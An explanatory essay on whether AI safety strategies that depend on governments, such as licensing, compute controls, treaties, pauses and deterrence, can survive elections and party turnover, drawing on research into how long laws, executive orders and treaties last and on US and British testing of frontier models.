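# Can AI Safety Strategies Survive a Decade of Changing Governments?

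## What AI safety strategies ask of governments

AI safety strategies are plans for making catastrophes from advanced AI very unlikely. These catastrophes include engineered pandemics, large cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI systems. Some of these plans need little from governments. Whoever is in office, companies can test their own models, and researchers can study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Many other plans need governments to adopt policies and keep them in place for years, such as controls on chip sales, licences for developers, a treaty or a pause in AI development. In a democracy, the politicians who start such a policy usually have to leave it to their successors. Party turnover, the transfer of executive power from one party or coalition to another, has ended some policies within a day, while others have survived it for half a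 century.

People who work on AI governance call their more ambitious plans "theories of victory," a term borrowed from military strategy. A theory of victory pairs a desired end state, in which the risk from AI is very low, with a plausible plan for reaching it. The end state has to last, because even a small yearly risk of extinction adds up to near certainty over a long enough time. One demanding version of the standard requires an arrangement that would hold for several hundred years or more. The end state also has to leave people free to change their minds later, which rules out a safe but permanent dictatorship. The plan has to be specific enough to act on, and it should still work if AI progresses faster than expected or proves harder to control. Over several hundred years, a theory of victory that relies on state action would have to survive dozens of elections, unless it reached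 a point where it no longer needed the state's constant attention.

### Five strategies that rely on states

The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* lists licensing regimes, controls on AI inputs, pauses, and agreements between states among the main policy proposals. A fifth proposal is deterrence between rival powers.

Licensing means that a company needs government permission before it trains or releases certain models, usually frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) cites as examples the American regulators of aviation, drugs and nuclear power, which require a company to show that its product is safe before selling it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) makes a case for licensing development as well as release, since thieves can steal a model, or insiders leak it, before its release. *Domestic frontier AI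 regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a more gradual route that starts with companies notifying the government of large training runs, then moves on to risk assessments and later to prior approval.

Licensing has had supporters in both parties. *Certified Safe* (2024) cites a joint framework by Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, that includes licences, and Senate testimony in favour of licensing from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In September 2026, Senate negotiators had a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A government that licenses models needs to keep staff who can judge them. It has to review each new model, refuse some and punish companies that go ahead anyway, for as long as companies keep building frontier models.

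Compute governance steers AI development by tracking or restricting the chips and data centres it needs. It is appealing because chips are physical objects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives three reasons why they make a good target: large training runs use so much power that outsiders can detect them, governments can keep advanced chips from chosen buyers, and regulators can count the arithmetic operations used to train a model as a rough measure of its capability. The European Union's AI Act already uses such a count to place duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Compute governance requires continuous administrative work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a global register of chips, a record of each chip's owners and checks on buyers. For real assurance, according to *Mechanisms to Verify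 International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), governments must account for nearly all AI chips and verify that they are being used harmlessly.

The work also gets harder every year, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. At the low end, the requirement falls by a factor of 81 over a four-year presidential term and about 59,000 over ten years. A threshold that catches every dangerous model in 2027 could miss most of them by 2031 if nobody lowers it. If progress continues long enough, a single consumer chip might be enough to develop a dangerous model. Compute governance would then stop working, though nobody knows how long that would take.

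An international agreement would put such controls into force in several countries at once. The fullest draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that employs Barnett and favours a worldwide halt to frontier development. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervises those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Governments would admit inspectors, search for hidden chips and restrict some AI research, for "potentially decades". *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that signatories have no technical means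 of switching off each other's projects, and concludes that they would comply mainly to avoid damaging their reputations. A new government that had campaigned against the agreement might not mind that damage much.

A pause is an agreed or imposed halt to some kinds of AI development, and its advocates propose very different lengths. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would stop advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill's ban on superintelligence, by contrast, has no end date. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define superintelligence broadly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across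 many domains. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want a global halt until researchers have good grounds for confidence, which they think could take decades.

A country that pauses AI development alone gains little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause with China, without enforcement elsewhere, would buy perhaps a couple of years. A longer pause would therefore require an international agreement. In September 2026 the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development, as *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported. Ten days later, President Donald Trump repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

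Deterrence needs no agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each great power lets the others know that it will sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. The means range from espionage and covert tampering to open cyberattacks and, at worst, strikes on data centres. A government has to watch its rivals' projects closely, keep the means of attack ready, make clear what would provoke an attack and stop chips from reaching terrorists. Most of this falls to the president, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, so it requires less from Congress than a licensing law does. But rivals must believe that a new president would carry out the previous one's threats.

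The three authors see the standoff as a way to buy time, "not meant to persist for decades". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that deterrence would slow both sides but argues that it invites military escalation, especially if better security made covert sabotage impossible and left missiles as the only means of attack.

### What a single lapse costs

A policy that stops for four years and then resumes may lose four years of its benefit or all of it. Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how far they could recover from each. He calls four reversible, including a breakdown of deterrence and a refusal by states to accept inspection. He rates six as difficult to reverse, including losing track of existing chips. He rates the remaining five as almost impossible to reverse, and all of them concern knowledge or software: advances in algorithms,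 new ways of building AI, and the creation, release or escape of a catastrophically dangerous model.

By that reckoning, a single lapse can defeat a long pause, or an agreement that amounts to one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but the finished model runs on a few. The files of the largest open models come to about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and nobody has found a way to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. A government that restored the pause after somebody had trained such a model would have to police every small cluster of chips able to run it. Even a short lapse could be enough, because the Berkeley draft lets chips in monitored data centres keep running existing models, and a state that withdrew could switch them to training almost at once. A state with chips but no data centre would need a little longer. The fastest construction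 of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, according to the figure Finke uses.

Deterrence tolerates gaps better, since a new president can renew a threat that the last one let lapse. That holds only if no rival finishes a dangerous project in the meantime. Compute governance falls in between. Chips built with tracking hardware stay easier to find even if a government loses interest, but authorities may never find chips smuggled during the gap.

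Licensing is the hardest case to place, because how much continuity it needs depends on what companies build while nobody is checking. If the frontier models of the next few years can do serious but limited harm, each year of review has lasting benefits, such as test methods and experienced inspectors, and a four-year gap means losing roughly four years of protection. But if one of those models could help a small group start a pandemic, and its developer publishes it during the gap, no later licence can recall it. People who disagree about how dangerous the coming models are will therefore disagree about how much continuity a licensing regime needs.

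The gains most likely to survive a gap are those that no later government has to maintain. A method for telling from the outside whether a chip is training a model remains available once invented, as do results in safety research and repairs to vulnerable software. Several of Barnett's near-term recommendations are of this kind, such as public funding for chip-monitoring research. His ratings are the judgements of one researcher whose institute wants a halt, and he concedes that nobody can say in advance where the points of no return lie. Still, it is hard to dispute that governments can undo some changes, such as the dismissal of inspectors, but not others, such as the publication of a model.

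### The legal instruments and who can undo them

Any of these strategies has to take some legal form, and in the United States the form decides who can end it.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order (a written instruction to federal agencies) | The president | Any later president, alone and at once |
| Agency rule | A federal agency, usually after inviting public comment | The agency under new leaders, usually by the same procedure; a court; Congress |
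| Statute | Both chambers of Congress and the president | Congress and the president together; Congress alone with two-thirds of each chamber; a court, if it violates the constitution |
| Treaty | The president, with two-thirds of the Senate | In practice the president alone, after any notice period |
| Executive agreement (an international agreement without the two-thirds vote) | The president, sometimes with an ordinary vote in Congress | In most cases a later president, alone |
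| State law | A state's legislature and governor, or its voters | The same state; Congress, by overriding it; a court |

Executive orders are the quickest kind of policy to introduce and to revoke. The think tank Brookings warned before the 2024 election that American AI policy was especially exposed to a change of president, because Congress had passed no comprehensive law and the White House had relied on its own powers. President Joe Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of advanced systems to share safety test results with the government. Trump promised to rescind it on his first day, and did so in January 2025. An order can also lead to a more durable law. Trump created the American AI Initiative by executive order in his first term, and Congress later wrote it into law.

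Agency rules take longer to remove. The agency must normally publish its plan, answer comments and give reasons that will stand up in court, which often takes more than a year. Export rules are largely exempt from this procedure and can change much faster. Congress can also cancel a recent rule with simple majorities and the president's signature.

Repealing a statute usually takes 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, the number needed to end debate, so a narrow new majority can seldom do it. But a hostile administration can weaken a law without repealing it by leaving posts empty, asking for less money or declining to enforce it. Broad discretion makes this easier. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the head of the new department would decide which systems count as "advanced" and could change the threshold over time (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government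 Permission to Train AI Models*). The drafters presumably expected the threshold to become stricter, but a later secretary might set it so high that no company needed a permit, without changing the law. Some statutes also have a sunset clause, so they expire on a set date unless Congress renews them.

Under US law, a treaty is easier to leave than to join. Joining takes 67 senators if all of them vote, but the Constitution does not mention leaving, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. International law is stricter about leaving. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, lets a state leave under the treaty's own terms or with the consent of all parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state generally may not withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies the right. Most comparable treaties do have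 an exit clause. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, a shorter period than in about 72 percent of the 86 agreements in an earlier survey. With four months' notice, a president who gave notice on taking office in January could leave the agreement by the end of May.

Presidents can also reach understandings that are not legally binding. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Without a treaty or statute, such understandings depend on the next leaders wanting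 to keep them.

State AI laws stay in force when the presidency changes, since no president can repeal them by order. Congress can override them, which is called preemption, and in 2026 members of both parties were working on it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by one Democrat and one Republican. The Senate draft that would create a federal power to block unsafe models would also override state AI laws, as Stan noted. States would then lose their own rules in exchange for a federal power that a later administration might choose not to use.

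How long each kind of instrument lasts in practice is a separate matter from how long the law would allow.

### The calendar to 2036

Two US presidential terms begin between December 2026 and December 2036, in January 2029 and January 2033. The winner of the November 2036 election takes office in January 2037, just after that period ends. Voters will also elect the full House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate five times in those years.

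The party holding the White House changed in 11 of the 19 presidential elections from 1952 to 2024: in 1952, 1960, 1968, 1976, 1980, 1992, 2000, 2008, 2016, 2020 and 2024. A strategy that depends on the same party staying in power until 2036 requires that party to win both the 2028 and 2032 elections. Of the 18 pairs of consecutive elections from 1952 to 2024, the party already in power won both times only in 1984 and 1988.

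Past elections are a less clear guide to when the change will come. Parties that had held the White House for one term lost it in 3 of 10 elections, while parties that had held it longer lost it in 8 of 9. The Republicans will have held it for one term in 2028, but the one-term record may not apply to them, because the sitting president was on the ballot in nine of those ten elections and Trump cannot run again. In the exception, 2024, the president's party lost.

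Democrats already won control of Congress from Republicans on November 3, 2026. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) puts them at 54 or more Senate seats and about 255 House seats. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member votes. Until January 2029, an AI safety statute therefore needs either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto, and a treaty needs around a dozen Republican senators.

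In parliamentary systems, elections can come early, and a government can fall between them. Britain must hold its next general election by August 2029 but may hold it sooner. A new British prime minister normally has a majority in the House of Commons and can repeal a predecessor's law without opposition votes, so a British statute has less protection from repeal than an American one. Coalitions make turnover less abrupt, because a party may stay in office when another party takes over the leadership. Germany's Social Democrats lost the chancellorship in 2025 but remained in the cabinet.

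One-party states also change course, sometimes faster than democracies do. China defended its strict "zero-COVID" controls for almost three years, then dropped most of them within weeks in December 2022 under the same leader. Aging leaders, factional shifts, economic trouble and public anger can all change a government's policy without a competitive election. The Chinese Communist Party holds a congress every five years, with the next due in 2027 and 2032, and any agreement between Washington and Beijing has to survive those congresses as well as American elections.

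## How long laws, orders and treaties usually last

Most policies outlast the governments that made them, largely because nobody tries very hard to remove them. Economists and political scientists have tracked what happened to thousands of laws, orders and agreements, nearly all of them American. The averages overstate how long AI safety policies are likely to last, because few people still argue about most of the policies studied, and a policy that one party campaigns against is much less likely to survive.

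### Close votes in American states

The longest record comes from state referendums, in which voters decide directly whether to adopt a policy. Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then at Stanford University, traced more than 800 state policies that had come to a close vote since 1900, according to the abstract in *Persistence in policy* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. He used close votes to test whether winning still made a difference decades later, because a policy that wins easily is popular and might have become law anyway.

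Freitas-Groff therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. A measure with 50.5 percent of the vote becomes law and one with 49.5 percent does not, although the two are about equally popular and rain on election day could have reversed the results. If measures that narrowly passed are in force far more often decades later than those that narrowly failed, the most likely cause is passage itself. He took measures within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold and estimated how much the share in force jumped there.

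Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After 100 years, just under 80 percent of the narrowly passed policies were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of the narrowly defeated ones. Most of the defeated policies that became law did so in the first few years or decades, and after that the gap hardly closed. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) found the same early catch-up in votes on land conservation. Towns that narrowly rejected a measure later held about 0.5 more referendums, on average, than towns that narrowly approved one.

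A policy's importance did not predict how long it lasted, whether Freitas-Groff measured importance by scoring the policy's impact or by using official forecasts of its cost. He attributes persistence to falling attention. A policy reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and afterwards campaigners and legislators move on, so the result of the vote stays in place. He found no evidence that policies created their own support over time, which political scientists call policy feedback.

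Falling attention might protect the parts of AI policy that attract little interest. A register of chips or a duty to report large training runs could easily drop out of the news once it was law. A pause is different, because it would cost some of the world's most valuable companies money for as long as it lasted, giving them every reason to keep it in the news. Each new generation of models would also renew the debate. Freitas-Groff found that policies likely to attract more interest after the vote were less persistent, although the difference was modest.

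A bigger problem is that he counted a policy as surviving if any version of it was still in force. An AI law could pass that test while protecting nobody, as when a fixed compute threshold remains law long after better algorithms have made it useless. Low attention helps such a law stay in force, but it also makes updates less likely.

State referendums may also have legal protection that other laws lack. In California, for example, the legislature generally cannot repeal a law that voters passed without their approval. Freitas-Groff found similar persistence in smaller samples of acts of Congress and of referendums abroad, which suggests that legal protection is not the main cause. In Congress, however, failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form, so the original vote mattered less there.

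### Executive orders

Executive orders should be the least durable policies, since a new president can cancel them with a signature. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a rule that changed all three times the White House changed parties between 1992 and 2009. In April 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush's in January 2009.

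Most executive orders are never revoked. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, studied the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for estimating how the risk of an event, such as revocation, changes over time. She found that how long an order lasted depended on the order itself and on the later political climate. Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, corrected her data and extended them to January 2021. They found that presidents never revoked about 75 percent of nearly 6,500 orders.

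One count suggests that a change of party hardly affects how often presidents reverse earlier executive orders. In Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (2017), James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee tallied 4,244 orders from Harry Truman to Obama and found that later presidents had reversed only 508, or about 12 percent. Presidents who took over from the other party reversed an average of 7.8 earlier orders a year, compared with 7.1 for those who succeeded a president of their own party. (The article labels these figures as percentages, but they are evidently counts, since 508 reversals over about 72 years is roughly seven a year.) Only 5 percent of reversals came in the first 30 days of a new administration.

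An order on AI may be more likely to be reversed than the average executive order, because most orders are routine. They revise the rules for courts martial, create advisory committees or pass a reporting duty from the president to a cabinet secretary, and an incoming president of either party has no reason to touch them. If 95 of every 100 orders were routine, a new president could reverse all five controversial ones and the overall reversal rate would be only 5 percent.

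Many of the reversals are routine too. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, which the White House described as "obsolete or inactive". These make up about 23 percent of the revocations in Thrower's original data. The Good Authority count evidently excludes them, since its highest total for any president is 64.

Counts of executive orders also leave out policies that presidents make by other means, such as memoranda, which have the same legal force. Reagan's "Mexico City policy" denied American aid to foreign organisations that provided abortions or advice about them. Clinton reversed it, George W. Bush restored it, Obama reversed it, Donald Trump restored and expanded it, and Joe Biden ended it. Clinton, Bush and Obama acted by memorandum.

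When Lowande and Poznansky excluded ceremonial orders and looked only at the presidential term after the one in which an order was issued, they did find an effect of party. The average chance of revocation in that term was 11 percent, and it was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party. Orders issued while the president's party controlled Congress were about 3 points more likely to be revoked, perhaps because such presidents compromise less.

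These estimates are fragile. Thrower's data listed 65 revocations under the wrong president. Even after correcting the errors, Lowande and Poznansky found that most of the political effects could be positive, negative or negligible, depending on which other variables they included. The effect of disagreement between the old president and the new one was the most consistent.

Both datasets also stop before Trump's second term. On January 20, 2025, he rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the order on AI. No president in the Good Authority count had reversed that many in a whole presidency.

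### Outcomes that a successor cannot undo

Some orders survive because revoking them would achieve very little. Lowande and Poznansky distinguish between a policy, which tells the government what to do in future, and its outcome, which is what then happens. They classed an outcome as hard to reverse if the order released something the government could not easily get back, such as land or secret documents, if it physically moved or altered property, or if it set aside assets or staff for a specific purpose. About 41 percent of orders met one of these conditions. Presidents later revoked 21 percent of these orders and 30 percent of the others. After allowing for political conditions, the gap in the following term was about 6.6 percentage points.

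In 2015, Obama recalled tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers and some other surplus military equipment from local police forces. The police handed it over within six months, and the Defense Department, which had little use for it, scrapped most of it. Trump revoked Obama's order in 2017, but the amount of military equipment in police hands did not rise, partly because most of the recalled equipment was gone.

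An earlier administration's decisions can keep a president from ending a policy. In January 2009 Obama ordered the Guantánamo Bay prison closed within a year, but it was still open when he left office. George W. Bush's administration had collected little evidence that would stand up in court, and its coercive interrogations had tainted some of what it had. That made the remaining prisoners hard to try, and other countries were reluctant to take them.

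The 9-point gap is a rough measure of this advantage because it depends on judging from the text of each order what it would do. Two people who independently coded a sample agreed 89 percent of the time. The gap probably also understates how durable such outcomes are. For example, Obama's recall of police equipment counts as a revoked order, although its main effect was permanent.

This explanation is a problem for AI safety because the effects of most restrictions on AI are easy to reverse. A licensing rule, a reporting duty or a pause stops working when the government stops enforcing it. Irreversible effects, such as the publication of a dangerous model, tend to come from lifting restrictions. A government that lifts restrictions for four years can therefore limit its successor's options more than one that imposes them.

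Some orders do have hard-to-reverse outcomes, such as an order that makes an agency publish its methods for testing models. But presidents can only use up or give away what the government already controls, and private companies own most of the chips, data centres and models at the frontier. Lowande and Poznansky found no orders with hard-to-reverse outcomes in education or social welfare, where presidents have few assets to dispose of. Across all subjects, the share of orders with such outcomes has fallen from more than half before the early 1950s to about a fifth since Reagan.

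### Statutes, programmes and agencies

Statutes are much harder to repeal than executive orders, but Congress often amends them. Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* that significant laws passed by diverse coalitions were less durable than those passed by strong, unified ones, which could write in what they wanted and protect it from later change. Unified government has the opposite effect on executive orders, making them slightly more vulnerable. A possible reason is that one president can revoke an order for going too far, whereas amending a statute takes a new majority, and a compromise leaves many people wanting to reopen it.

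A bargain between the parties might still make an AI law last, despite this finding. Maltzman and Shipan measured how soon Congress amended a law, and an amendment can strengthen it. If Congress lowered a compute threshold every three years to keep up with better algorithms, the law would look short-lived in their data but would be far more useful than one that was never amended.

A statute can also survive while the work under it shrinks. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, followed federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003 and found that Congress commonly restructured or ended them and often changed their funding substantially. Programmes were most at risk when the party make-up of Congress differed greatly from that of the Congress that had created them. Midterm elections therefore matter for AI policy as well as presidential ones.

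The political scientist David Lewis found that more than half of the federal agencies created after 1946 had ended by 1997, and that changes of political control were among the main causes.

These findings are hard to reconcile with state policies that last a century, unless the kind of policy affects how long it lasts. A ban or a duty can stay in law without funding until its opponents find the time and votes to repeal it, whereas a programme needs money every year, which gives its opponents a regular chance to cut it. Licensing and compute governance both depend on expert staff and inspectors, so the record of programmes and agencies is probably a better guide to their survival than the record of referendums.

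### Treaties and executive agreements

Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* compares how long treaties and congressional-executive agreements last, using 7,966 agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012. Congressional-executive agreements need only ordinary majorities in both chambers. Treaties lasted longer, after allowing for differences in subject, partner country and president. Nyarko takes this as evidence that the treaty form signals a more serious promise. He counted an agreement as over when it dropped out of *Treaties in Force*, the US government's list of current agreements.

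Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that many agreements end because their makers meant them to. The United States and Taiwan made four successive agreements on farm exports between 1957 and 1967, changing the goods and quantities each time. Nyarko's method would make each expiry look like a failure, even though the cooperation continued. Koremenos compares this to a patient who stops visiting the hospital because a broken limb has healed.

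In her own random sample of 234 international agreements, most had a planned end. Among the 76 that involved the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to be temporary and to deal with subjects whose future was hard to predict.

Her objection weakens Nyarko's conclusion but does not overturn it, because she did not rerun his analysis with planned duration included. Agreements that can win two-thirds of the Senate also probably have unusually broad support already, which would help them last in any legal form. An AI agreement that narrowly passed the Senate in a moment of alarm might therefore not last as long as the average treaty.

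Koremenos also argues that a fixed term can make cooperation possible where a permanent agreement would fail. When coffee-growing countries negotiated export quotas in 1962, Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African producers expected to export more and wanted quotas that allowed it. A limited term let both sides accept the deal. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in the 1962 agreement to 30.8 percent in that of 1983.

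An agreement to limit computing power could face the same dispute between countries that are ahead and countries that expect to catch up, and neither side knows what AI will look like in ten years. A fixed term might therefore persuade governments to join that would refuse a permanent cap. But it would also let any government leave at the end of the term by not renewing, and a lapse could do far more lasting damage than a gap between coffee agreements.

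### The odds over two elections

The risk of repeal builds up with each election. If an election brings the other party to power with probability *c*, and the new party then repeals the policy with probability *r*, the policy has a *cr* chance of being lost at any one election and a (1 − *cr*)² chance of surviving two. The White House changed parties in 11 of the last 19 presidential elections, so *c* is about 0.58. If *r* is 0.1, *cr* is about 0.058, and the policy has about an 89% chance of surviving two elections.

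| Chance that a new party repeals the policy (*r*) | One country keeps it through two elections | Four countries all keep it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 23% | 0.3% |

These values of *r* are illustrative, and nobody has measured *r* for an AI policy. Historical studies suggest that it can vary widely. Based on figures from Lowande and Poznansky, *r* is probably between 0.1 and 0.15 for an ordinary executive order, but it was close to 1 for the union notice and the Mexico City policy. The narrowly passed state referendums had an 80 percent chance of lasting a century, which implies an *r* of about 0.015 if the states changed parties as often as the White House does.

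Even if *r* is low, a policy that has to last for generations will probably not survive. At an *r* of 0.1, its chance of surviving falls from 89 percent over two elections to about 23 percent over 25 elections, or a century of presidential terms.

The formula treats each election and each repeal decision as independent of earlier ones, which is unrealistic. Parties that have held the White House for a long time lose it more often, and a policy that has survived one hostile government may be safer under the next. The formula also adds a risk of repeal when the party that made the policy returns to power. If only the opposing party would repeal the policy, and would decide once on taking office, the three survival figures rise to 92, 59 and 26 percent.

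However, the formula ignores reversals within one party, which lower the chance of survival. The Good Authority count suggests that these are common, at least for orders. If *r* is 0.1, adding a 5 percent chance of repeal at each election that the governing party wins lowers the chance of surviving two elections from 89 to 85 percent.

The four-country column applies the American turnover rate to all four countries, which no real group would match, and assumes that their decisions are unrelated. It also treats a single departure as failure, which is a strict test. If the agreement could survive the loss of any one member, its chance of lasting at *r* = 0.1 would rise from 62 to about 94 percent. For an AI agreement led by the United States and China, this tolerance would help only if the country that left was neither of them.

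## Government testing of frontier models in America and Britain

In late 2023, the United States and Britain each founded an institute to test frontier models. Power has since changed hands once in each country, and testing has continued in both. In the United States, however, the accompanying legal duty lasted less than 15 months, and the scheme that followed is voluntary and largely secret.

### Biden's order and what outlived it

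Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. The text in the Federal Register (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from companies that were developing the largest models or planned to. The companies had to disclose current and planned training runs, who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they protected both from attack. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get a model to do something harmful. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. The order did not require companies to get permission to train or release a model.

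The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to collect the reports every quarter, but had not finalized it when Biden left office. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

The AI Safety Institute carried on after Biden's order was revoked, because the order had not created it. The Commerce Department had set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to do technical work that the order called for. Its access to models came from voluntary agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in 2024, not from the order. The agreements covered major new models before and after their release.

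In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the Commerce Department announcement, although the institute had no power to limit anyone. MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the change as the same core mission under a new name. CIO Dive noted a concern that proposed budget cuts and the loss of key staff would leave NIST unable to do the work.

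Some of the work still grew. Under Biden, the institute had started a taskforce in which several departments and the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, jointly tested AI for national security risks. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST.

### The order of June 2026

On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its two agreements from 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put speed first. Part of the reason for the change was Mythos, a model that its developer, Anthropic, considered too dangerous for public release. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported that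 Mythos helped inspire the first draft of a new executive order.

Trump was due to sign that draft on May 21 but refused a few hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former chief adviser on AI, raised concerns. The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days. Some in the industry wanted 14, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR (2026). On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in private. It set the limit at 30 days but otherwise differed little from the draft. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger argument.

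The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the new order, still praised Trump for eliminating Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies". Presidents can evidently restore part of a predecessor's policy without acknowledging it.

### The two orders compared

| | Executive Order 14110 (Biden, 2023) | Executive Order 14409 (Trump, 2026) |
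|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations in training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, until Commerce set other conditions | A classified test of a model's hacking ability |
| Legal force | Mandatory reporting under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| What the government receives | Information about training, security and test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners |
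| Agency in charge | Commerce, with testing guidance from NIST | The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, consulting NIST and others; the NSA director decides which models count |
| Risks covered | Biological weapons, hacking, influence over real or virtual events, self-replication; separate Energy Department work on nuclear, chemical and other threats | Hacking |

Biden's trigger was public, and it was easy to apply because a company knows how much computation it has used. But like any fixed threshold, it would have gone out of date. Even at the slowest rate of algorithmic improvement that Barnett cites, by June 2026 a developer could have matched a 10²⁶-operation model from October 2023 with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and would not have had to report it unless Commerce had lowered the threshold. A test of what a model can do doesn't go out of date in this way, but somebody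 has to run it, and outsiders cannot check a classified threshold or notice when an official moves it.

The new order legally requires less than Biden's reporting rules did, but it offers the government access to the model itself, which those rules did not. The details favour the companies. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that allows two days still follows the order. The period also ends when the model goes to "trusted partners" such as operators of critical infrastructure, which may be well before the public gets it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists further possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger.

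*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) contains a clause that rules out reading its section on frontier models as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause limits only what officials can do under that section. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and agencies keep the powers they already have under other laws.

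The NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a given model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch a mistake, and proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, assess the evaluations independently. The NSA is more secure than a small office in the Commerce Department, because no president is likely to close it and its staff will still be there after the next election. But because it works in secret, it can also stop a programme without the knowledge of the people who would normally campaign to save it.

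The narrower range of risks covered is probably the most serious loss. Under Biden's order, companies had to report any red-team results on whether a model could copy or spread itself, which matters to anyone worried about losing control of AI. Trump's order has no comparable requirement. The congressional analysts describe the change as an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security.

### How the framework stands

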